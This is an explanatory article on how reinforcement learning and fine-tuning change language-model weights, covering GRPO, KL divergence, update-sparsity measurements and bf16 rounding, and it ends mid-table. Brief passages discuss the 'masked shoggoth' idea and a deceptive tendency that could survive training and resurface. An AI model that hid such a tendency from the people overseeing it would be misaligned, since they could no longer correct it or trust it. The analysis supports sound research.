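# Sparse parameter updates and low forgetting in reinforcement learning of language models, and whether they show that training adds only a thin layer

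## How post-training changes a language model, and the claim that the change is thin

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers build one in two stages. Pretraining sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training covers all later training and turns the model into a system that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. Researchers disagree about how much this second stage changes the model. A common view is that it adds only a thin layer to a model that pretraining has more or less finished. People often support this view with two findings from 2025, that reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged and that a model loses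 little of its earlier ability in the process.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Predicting text already takes a good deal of skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model can reliably continue that text only if it can carry out the steps of long multiplication. But a base model uses what it has learned to continue documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's base models, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant breeders' rights and calendar facts for 2009. Tülu 3 405B,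 a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

Two kinds of training produce most of that difference. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them. SFT uses the same token-by-token computation as pretraining, but on different data. It makes both the content and the phrasing of the examples more probable.

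In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying a fixed answer. Each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, which suits mathematics and code. The RL literature calls the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

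### One step of GRPO

Much of the RLVR literature uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

Suppose the current model answers a maths question eight times and gets it right three times. The checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, the scheme laid out in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

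- correct answer: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) also notes. Dividing by seven rather than eight when computing the variance gives +1.21 and −0.72.

Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. For each token, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the token's probability, multiplies the result by the advantage and averages over the group. This pushes the probability of tokens in the three correct answers up and of tokens in the five wrong answers down, including tokens in any sound steps the wrong answers contain.

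Suppose the eight answers differ only in method. The three correct ones use method A, the five wrong ones use method B, and the model currently picks A with probability 0.375. If the log-odds of A were a single adjustable number, the average push on it would be 0.484. A step size of 0.5 would raise the log-odds by 0.24 and the probability of A to about 0.43. The updated model would then generate the next eight answers. A real network has no separate number for this choice. The weights that favour method A also affect the model's other behaviour, so training on one task can damage performance on another.

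If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward for that question does not change the weights. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Lambert describes a trade-off in which dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, but some of these are hard questions where the model can learn the most from a single correct answer.

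GRPO also has two ways of limiting how much the model changes. The first, clipping, limits how far a single batch of answers can move a token's probability. With the limit at 20 per cent, a token from a correct answer gets no further upward push once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling. The second is a penalty on distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was when RL began. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and made one update per batch. With a single update, clipping has no effect, because the probabilities have not yet changed when the program computes the update.

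### KL divergence and its two directions

The distance in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, because the weights in the sum come from P.

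Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. The starting model, meaning the model before the training under study, says yes half the time. After training it says yes 90 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the two orders give:

- KL(starting || trained) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51
- KL(trained || starting) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

When the comparison is between a trained model and its starting model, forward KL is KL(starting || trained) and reverse KL is KL(trained || starting). Some papers attach the same names to other pairs, such as the trained model and an ideal target, so the pair needs stating each time. The gap between the directions widens as the trained model gives up saying no:

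| Trained model says yes | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Forward KL grows without limit here, while reverse KL levels off at about 0.69. Forward KL is large when the trained model has dropped something the starting model often did, and reverse KL is large when the trained model often does something the starting model almost never did. GRPO penalizes reverse KL, so the penalty is small when a model settles on one of its old answers and large when it adopts an answer it used to give one time in a million.

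Nobody can sum over every possible response to a prompt, so researchers estimate KL from sampled text. Their estimate therefore applies only to the prompts they chose.

### On-policy data and forgetting

The eight answers in the GRPO example are on-policy data because the current version of the model produced them. SFT examples are usually off-policy because they come from people or another model. But SFT can also use the model's own answers. In rejection sampling, a developer samples answers from a model, throws away the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* compares a version that samples all the answers from the initial model with one that samples fresh answers from the model as it changes. The two performed about equally well early in training, when the initial and current models were still nearly identical, but the version with fresh answers did clearly better later.

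Large RL systems are seldom strictly on-policy either. As Lambert explains, they often generate answers on one set of machines and update weights on another, so some answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

Forgetting is a fall in performance, compared with the starting model, on tasks outside the training task. DeepSeek saw a severe case when it continued pretraining a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens of code, the model solved 40 per cent of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised its score on GSM8K, a school-maths test, from 5.9 to 21.9 per cent, but cut its MBPP score to 17 per cent. Training on a mix of code and mathematics instead kept the MBPP score at 39.4 per cent.

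Post-training can do the same on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, only on customers' tasks could make it worse at some academic language tasks, an effect called an "alignment tax". To counter this, OpenAI mixed a little of the original pretraining data into the RL stage, which worked better than a heavier KL penalty.

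### Where the thin-layer claim came from

The thin-layer claim is that post-training leaves the base model essentially intact and adds a shallow change on top. An early version appears in OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement of January 2022. OpenAI suggested that one way to see the training is that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. It argued that post-training had little capacity to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data that went into pretraining.

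The image that made the idea famous appeared on 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, when a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted two rough drawings of a shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed monster from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. One was labelled "GPT-3". The other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", showed the same creature with a small smiley-face mask. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* lists it as the earliest known picture of its kind. The post was a reply to another user's remark that people could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had modified it to be understandable. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a scholarly history of the meme, connect that remark to the idea that the base model is a mirror of humanity, which people could face only once it wore a mask.

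The artist, @TetraspaceWest, told the New York Times that the creature stood for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand, and that it did not have to be evil or sentient (quoted in O'Toole, 2024, *Meme in AI*). But many people have understood the image in a way closer to O'Toole's own reading, that the mask "is only a superficial alteration".

Four weeks later, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Janus Simulators*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander turned the drawing into a theory of training. He built on a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who had argued that a base model is a simulator that can produce many characters but is not any of them. Alexander came to think that the model is still a simulator after RLHF, though he had previously assumed that RLHF turned it into something else. He thought human ratings had only narrowed its range of characters: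 "Now it only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the academic version of this claim in *LIMA*. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, without any RL, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. The workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. This was a striking result for so little data, but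 it measured which chat answers people liked and is much weaker evidence on whether post-training can teach a model to solve harder problems.

Later work examined that gap. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training on about 100 examples fixed most errors of style and format, but the answers were still often wrong. Reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar split. Adding only the superficial part of alignment to a base model was enough for safety and for reducing toxic output, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

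Lambert accepts that the base model sets most of the final system's potential and that post-training draws it out, a view he calls the elicitation theory. But he rejects the word "superficial", because RL on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and so raise its scores across a range of reasoning tests. He expects even the elicitation theory to hold mainly for light post-training.

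Part of the problem was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead use the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that adapted a model to strong performance on some tasks. With only a pretrained model, though, reaching the best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, post-training makes strong performance that was already possible after pretraining much easier to reach.

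### Parameters, behaviour and dispositions

People who call post-training thin may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another.

People who call the change thin may mean that few weights change. That number depends on what is counted. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains add-on matrices with less than 1 per cent as many parameters as the model, but merging them into the model can alter almost every entry in the weight matrices they modify. The number of changed weights also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changes, since a small change in the right place can flip an answer and many tiny changes can cancel out.

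Or they may mean that the output distribution moves little, which is a claim about behaviour and is usually measured with KL divergence. People might take an early result in *DeepSeekMath* as evidence for this. RL made the model's most common answer right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right, which suggests that training had mostly shifted probability towards answers the model could already produce. Such a shift can still change behaviour a lot, as when a model goes from giving an answer one time in ten to nine times in ten. A small mean KL over all prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them, for example if training transforms the responses to one prompt in a thousand and leaves the rest alone.

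According to the mask picture, the base model's dispositions persist underneath, whatever the model now does on ordinary prompts. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic contrast two versions of this idea. In the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has an agency of its own and acts out the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. In the "operating system" view, the network is more like a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant is a character running inside it. They leave open how far either view is true. Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, asks whether post-training conceals a stable agent, selects one of many latent personas, or constructs a default persona in a system that has no single self. In the last two cases, much of the base model could survive without containing a hidden agent.

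A developer who trains a model to stop deceiving people needs to change its tendency to deceive. The number of altered weights and a small KL divergence on ordinary prompts do not show whether that tendency has changed. An unusual prompt or further training might bring the deception back if the old tendency is still there. But if training has replaced it, these measurements would be no reason to distrust the model.

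## How many weights change: the measurements of update sparsity

The most direct test of whether post-training adds only a thin layer is to compare a model's weights before and after it and count how many are the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for a range of published models. They found that RL left most weights unchanged, while SFT changed nearly all of them. Later measurements confirm the contrast, but the percentages depend heavily on the criterion for counting two values as equal. A change to few weights can also still be complicated.

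### The definition and the first results

Update sparsity is the share of weights that have the same value before and after training. For a model with n weights, θ⁰ before training and θ¹ after it,

sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If training changes three weights out of ten, update sparsity is 70 per cent. The term describes only the change. The trained model itself is as dense as the one it came from.

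Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of published checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). All of them used bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. They counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵. By that rule, 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of weights stayed the same in the ten models in their main comparison, compared with only about 6 to 15 per cent after SFT.

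One of the ten was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO from a base model, without SFT. After more than 8,000 training steps, 86.0 per cent of its 671 billion weights were unchanged, but about 94 billion had changed.

Six of the ten "RL" models did not learn from their own samples during training. Their developers used preference methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs with one response marked as better, and KTO, which trains on responses marked as good or bad. These methods don't count as RL under the definition used here. The four models trained on-policy have update sparsity between 68.5 and 86.0 per cent, and both figures above 95 per cent come from preference methods.

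Mukherjee and colleagues proposed that such different methods gave similar results because updates are sparse when the training data resembles what the model already produces. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers (SFT by rejection sampling), 91.2 per cent of weights stayed the same. A version that repeats the sampling as the model changes left 69.4 per cent the same. But in Zephyr-7B-beta, where DPO used data unlike the model's own output, only 7.7 per cent stayed the same. A KL penalty made little difference. A GRPO run left 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it.

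This suggests that sparse and dense updates don't correspond neatly to RL and SFT. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because several of the comparisons use published models whose training also differed in other ways. One of these is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and can by itself alter the number of weights that change.

### Sparse, low-rank and small changes

It is easy to assume that a sparse change must be a simple one. But the number of entries that change, the number of independent directions in the change (its rank) and its overall size are three separate things. Here are two possible changes to a 4-by-4 weight matrix:

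```
       Change A                     Change B
 0.2   0    0    0           0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
  0   0.2   0    0           0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
  0    0   0.2   0           0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
  0    0    0   0.2          0.1  0.1  0.1  0.1
```

The matrix turns four input numbers into four output numbers. Change A alters 4 of the 16 entries, so its sparsity is 75 per cent. It adds 0.2 times each input to the matching output, so it can change all four outputs independently and has a rank of 4, the highest possible.

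Change B alters every entry, so its sparsity is zero. But its rank is 1, because it adds the same amount to every output, 0.1 times the sum of the inputs. LoRA updates also have low rank and change many entries.

Both changes have a size of 0.4 by the usual measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing either one by 1,000 would shrink it without affecting its exact sparsity or its rank.

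Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the updates in four models and found averages between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum, so the updates were nearly full rank. DeepSeekMath 7B, the only GRPO model of the four, averaged 99.4 per cent.

The changes were also spread across the network. In the DPO and PRIME models examined (PRIME is an on-policy RL method that also rewards intermediate steps), nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalization, a small set of parameters that rescale signals inside the network, which hardly changed. So "thin layer" can't mean that training changes only the last few layers.

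### What "nearly full rank" leaves out

Almost any scattered change to a large matrix has a rank close to the maximum, so such a rank is not a finding specific to RL. Rank also doesn't measure how strong each direction is. If the last three 0.2s in change A became 0.002, its rank would still be 4, although one direction would account for more than 99.9 per cent of the sum of squares.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared real updates with random matrices of the same shape. In an SFT run on a small Qwen model, 97 per cent of the update's directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. The figure for random matrices was 99.6 per cent, so by this count the update looked almost random. A second measure, stable rank, is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest. The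 update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of random matrices, because it had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

Rounding can produce many of those weak directions. Altaf found that 52 per cent of entries were exactly unchanged in the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and only 3 per cent of the update's directions were stronger than any that simulated rounding error could produce. Mukherjee and colleagues do not give the threshold they used to measure rank, so it is hard to tell how much of the 99 per cent comes from rounding.

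Other work suggests that the strongest direction in each matrix's update produces much of the improvement from training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only that direction, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting model had 99.17 per cent of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. They describe this as recovering over 99 per cent of the gains, but they divided the resulting model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, which overstates the share of the gain recovered. If training raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, a model that scores 79.2 per cent has 99 per cent of the final accuracy but 96 per cent of the gain.

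Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the remaining directions hold most of the update's sum of squares, and that removing them usually lowers scores outside mathematics. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a variant of GRPO, keeping only the strongest direction cut the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 86.5 to 83.4 per cent, and the score for following instructions from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent.

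Cai and colleagues report that updates from SFT, and from training on another model's outputs, were 10 to 100 times larger than those from RL.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training the changed weights alone would be enough. They first trained a model in the usual way and recorded which weights changed. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but let only those weights change by setting the gradients of all the others to zero.

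They tried this with DPO and with PRIME. The second model had the same values as the first for 94.0 per cent of weights with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME, and it did as well or better on every test. With DPO, average accuracy over five tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9 per cent. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 69.8 to 72.2 per cent. The gain is 12 problems, so it is better evidence that freezing the other weights did no harm than that it helped.

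The overall match between the weights overstates how closely the two runs agree, because the second run froze the weights that the first left unchanged, and those match automatically. If the first run left 80 per cent of weights unchanged, an overall match of 94 per cent means that the other 20 per cent contributed 14 percentage points, so 70 per cent of the weights that were free to move matched.

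Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models were identical under a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴. But the learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so many weights may also have ended up within 10⁻⁴ of their starting values. The perfect match is hard to interpret without knowing how many did.

The good accuracy also does not show that this particular set of weights is special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that RLVR also works when it trains only a sparse, randomly chosen set of weights, and that many different random sets succeed. Its tests used Qwen models on reasoning tasks. A model may have many small sets of weights that are each sufficient for the task.

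### Overlap between training runs

The choice of weights does not seem to be arbitrary. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with DPO, using different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7 per cent of the weights. By chance, 36.7 per cent of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other, but the actual overlap was about 60.5 per cent.

The overlap stayed above chance when more than the seed differed. The hardest test compared a DPO model with a PRIME model, which differed in data, seed and method. The DPO model had changed 12.9 per cent of its weights and the PRIME model 23.0 per cent. PRIME had also changed 59.1 per cent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0 per cent expected by chance. DPO had changed 33.2 per cent of the weights that PRIME changed, compared with 12.9 per cent expected by chance.

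So something about the starting model influences which weights change. The number format may explain part of this influence, because the same small update is more likely to alter the stored value of a small weight than of a large one. But even when two runs differed only in their seed, about four in ten of the weights that one run changed were unchanged in the other.

### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

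The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.0000076 near 0.001.

The effect of a tolerance of 0.00001 therefore depends on the size of the weight. For a weight near 0.02, the smallest change that bf16 can record is about 12 times the tolerance, so every recorded change counts. A weight near 0.001 can move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The test misses this change, even though the weight moves by more than a hundred representable values.

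In a comparison of two stored bf16 checkpoints, a fixed tolerance can only make the update look sparser than it is. Zhu and colleagues write that it can also show changes that never happened, and give the example of two numbers near 1,024 that differ by 0.001. But bf16 can hold neither number, because its values in that range are 8 apart.

An appendix table by Mukherjee and colleagues shows how much this matters. It repeats the count with tolerances down to 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact comparison:

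| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |

The tolerance, below which a change in a weight is not counted, hardly affects the figure for DeepSeekMath. It matters much more for the KTO model, which has the 96.0 per cent at the top of the headline range. Training changed 28.2 per cent of that model's weights, but about six in seven of those changes fell below the tolerance. The same appendix includes a preference-trained model, mistral-orpo-alpha, with only 53.2 per cent of its weights unchanged even with the tolerance applied, well below the 68.5 per cent given as the minimum in the main comparison.

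### Measuring again with an exact test

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged only if its two values differ by no more than 0.1 per cent of the larger one. Any two different bf16 values of normal size differ by more than 0.39 per cent, so values that pass this test are identical.

With this test, RL left between 36.3 and 91.7 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent. The two lowest RL figures come from unusually long training runs. Without them the RL range starts at 45.5 per cent. Three groups of models from their data show the contrast:

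| Models | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and three RL models built on it | 2.8% | 45.5% to 53.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| UniReason 14B | 18.8% | 68.3% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because both UniReason models started from the same base model and reached similar performance in mathematics. One was trained with SFT and the other with RL, and RL left more than three times as many weights unchanged as SFT did. In the first two rows, RL started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the two stages had different starting points and purposes.

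*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, using the old tolerance of 10⁻⁵. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, it reports 77.4 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 53.8 per cent in the exact test. For DeepCoder, a programming model, the figures are 70.3 and 45.5 per cent. RL therefore changed more than half of DeepCoder's stored weights by the exact test, but fewer than a third with the tolerance.

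RL usually leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does, but Wu and colleagues also found exceptions. One SFT model had 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged, compared with 46.5 per cent in one of their RL models. So you can't tell from sparsity alone whether a model was trained with RL or SFT.

All of these figures compare weights stored in bf16, but training often also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. In a GRPO run on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that a single update changed fewer than 1 per cent of the bf16 weights but 99.46 per cent of the 32-bit ones. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, likewise found that about 99 per cent of bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The unchanged share is lower over a whole training run because small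 changes in the 32-bit copy can add up until the bf16 value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues had described about 70 per cent of the weights in the PRIME model as untouched throughout training, but many of them may have changed by too little to show in bf16.

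## Why most stored weights stay the same: rounding, learning rate and optimizer

How many bf16 weights RL changes depends on the size of the training steps compared with the gaps between bf16 values. The step size is largely set by the learning rate and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Developers tend to use much lower learning rates for RL than for SFT. The lower rates explain a good part of the difference in sparsity, but not why RL changes some weights and not others.

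### One weight over 21 steps

Suppose a weight is near 0.02 and each training step adds 0.000003 to it. The bf16 values in that range are about 0.000122 apart, so the next value above 0.0200195 is 0.0201416. If the weight starts at 0.0200195, one step takes it to 0.0200225, which rounds back to 0.0200195. A program that kept its weights only in bf16 would lose every one of these steps.

For a weight near 0.0001, the gap between neighboring bf16 values is only about 0.0000005, so the same step moves the weight past roughly six of them and changes the stored value immediately.

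The 32-bit master copy that training programs usually keep gets round the problem. The program adds each step to this copy, then rounds the result to bf16 to run the model, so small steps can add up:

| Steps taken | 32-bit master copy | bf16 weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200225 | 0.0200195 |
| 20 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 |
| 21 | 0.0200825 | 0.0201416 |

The halfway point between the two bf16 values is about 0.0200806, and the 21st step crosses it. The bf16 weight then jumps by about 40 times the size of a single step and stays the same for about 40 steps. So even if every weight near 0.02 moved steadily in one direction, only about one in 40 would change its bf16 value at any given step.

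### Why Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate

Most language-model training uses an optimizer called Adam, or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. Leaving out small corrections, it computes

step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

A weight's gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, changing that weight would affect the training objective. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the fraction is 0.001/0.001, or 1, and the step equals the learning rate. The same happens if the gradient stays at 0.000001, so a weight with a weak but steady gradient moves as far as one with a strong and steady gradient. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its average shrinks and so does the step.

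Miahi and Belilovsky proved that a single update to a weight cannot exceed 10 times the learning rate with Adam's default settings, or about 1.4 times with settings common for language models. At the learning rate in their experiments, 3 × 10⁻⁶, the default settings allow a step of at most 0.00003, which is about half the change needed to move a weight from 0.0200195 to the next bf16 value.

Researchers trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on competition mathematics problems. About 99 per cent of the gradients were non-zero at each step, so missing gradients can't explain why about 99 per cent of the bf16 weights stayed the same. Most of the weights were too large for such small updates to survive rounding to bf16. At this learning rate, a typical update is small compared with the gap between neighbouring bf16 values for any weight above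 about 0.0008 in magnitude, and between 94.8 and 97.6 per cent of the weights in the five models are above that size.

As Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of training, the share of unchanged weights fell from near 100 per cent to about 98 per cent. It then recovered to between 99 and 99.5 per cent while the learning rate stayed constant, probably because Adam's two running averages took time to settle.

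In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked the rounding of each weight in Qwen3-8B. They saved the 32-bit weights at consecutive steps and compared each weight's change with the gap between neighbouring bf16 values at that point. Only 1.27 per cent of the weights that changed in 32 bits also changed in bf16. Almost all the others had moved by less than half a gap.

*SparseRL-Sync* also covers two other number formats, FP16 and FP8, in its GRPO run:

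| Number format | Weights changed by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has 1,024 values between consecutive powers of two and bf16 has 128, so FP16 rounds away fewer of the small weight changes. FP8 uses only 8 bits and rounds away nearly all of them.

### Training in 32 bits

If bf16 causes the sparsity, training without bf16 should remove it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model entirely in 32 bits. The model did just as well on its task, and the sparsity disappeared, though Zhu and colleagues describe the result as sparsity that "mostly vanishes".

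So RL doesn't need sparse updates to work. The test is less informative about whether the model changed more in 32 bits, because two runs could make nearly the same changes, with the 32-bit format recording all of them and the other format recording only the largest.

### What rounding leaves unexplained

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity. They point out that verl, a popular program for RL training, uses 32 bits for both the optimizer's running averages and gradient accumulation, so small updates should add up until they change the stored weights. In their view, many weights stay the same because RL consistently makes only tiny changes to them, and bf16 rounding hides those changes, which makes the update look sparse.

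Zhu and colleagues have a good point, but only if the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights themselves, because precise gradients don't help if the program then rounds the step away. With such a copy, rounding could hide the movement of a weight near 0.02 for 20 steps at a steady 0.000003 per step. After 400 steps, the weight would have moved by 0.0012, which is about ten times the gap between neighboring bf16 values and too far for rounding to hide.

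Measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that weights rarely move steadily in one direction. When they compared bf16 weights 32 steps apart, more than 97 per cent were the same. If each weight had moved by the learning rate in a constant direction at every step, most weights of typical size would have changed by then.

Steps in different directions partly cancel, which can keep the number of changed weights low over a whole run. If each step of 0.000003 is equally likely to go up or down, a weight's typical net change grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 400 steps it is 20 × 0.000003, or 0.00006, which is about half the gap between adjacent bf16 values near 0.02. Roughly two in three weights of that size would still have their original bf16 value. Gradients that keep changing direction are enough to produce this, without any preference for particular weights.

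There is some evidence that RL gradients cancel out across steps more than SFT gradients do. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured how well each new gradient lined up with Adam's running average of earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The alignment was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. If that held for most weights, SFT's steps would add up while RL's largely cancelled. But the measure combines all the weights into one number, and the weights with the largest gradients dominate it, so it may not describe a typical weight.

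Zhu and colleagues tested their own account by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This is strong evidence against the idea that most weights have a gradient of zero, because zero multiplied by a higher learning rate is still zero. Zhu and colleagues take that idea to be the explanation in the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues. The result doesn't help to decide between rounding and a preference for certain weights, because larger steps would get past the rounding threshold in either case. Miahi and Belilovsky also found less sparsity at higher learning rates, and attribute it to rounding.

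The locations of the changed weights are better evidence for a preference. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different data and, in some cases, with different RL methods. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both models by the number changed in at least one. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged between 55 and 60 per cent, depending on the matrix, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance.

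Rounding should produce some of this overlap too, since all five models started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found more small weights among the changed ones than chance would predict. They attribute the rest of the pattern to structure that pretraining leaves in the weight matrices, but we can't separate that from the effect of weight size using the overlap figures alone.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 32-bit measurements leave little doubt that rounding explains why so few bf16 values change at each step. Zhu and colleagues mainly ask which values change, and the size of the step can't explain that.

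### The learning rates behind the published models

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) reports the learning rates used to train the published models in the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues. The median was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the three SFT models and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the nine RL and preference-trained models with a known learning rate. DeepSeek did not disclose the learning rate for R1-Zero.

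In three cases the list covers both the SFT stage and the stage that followed it:

| Model | SFT | Next stage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (DPO) | 10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (DPO) | 4 |
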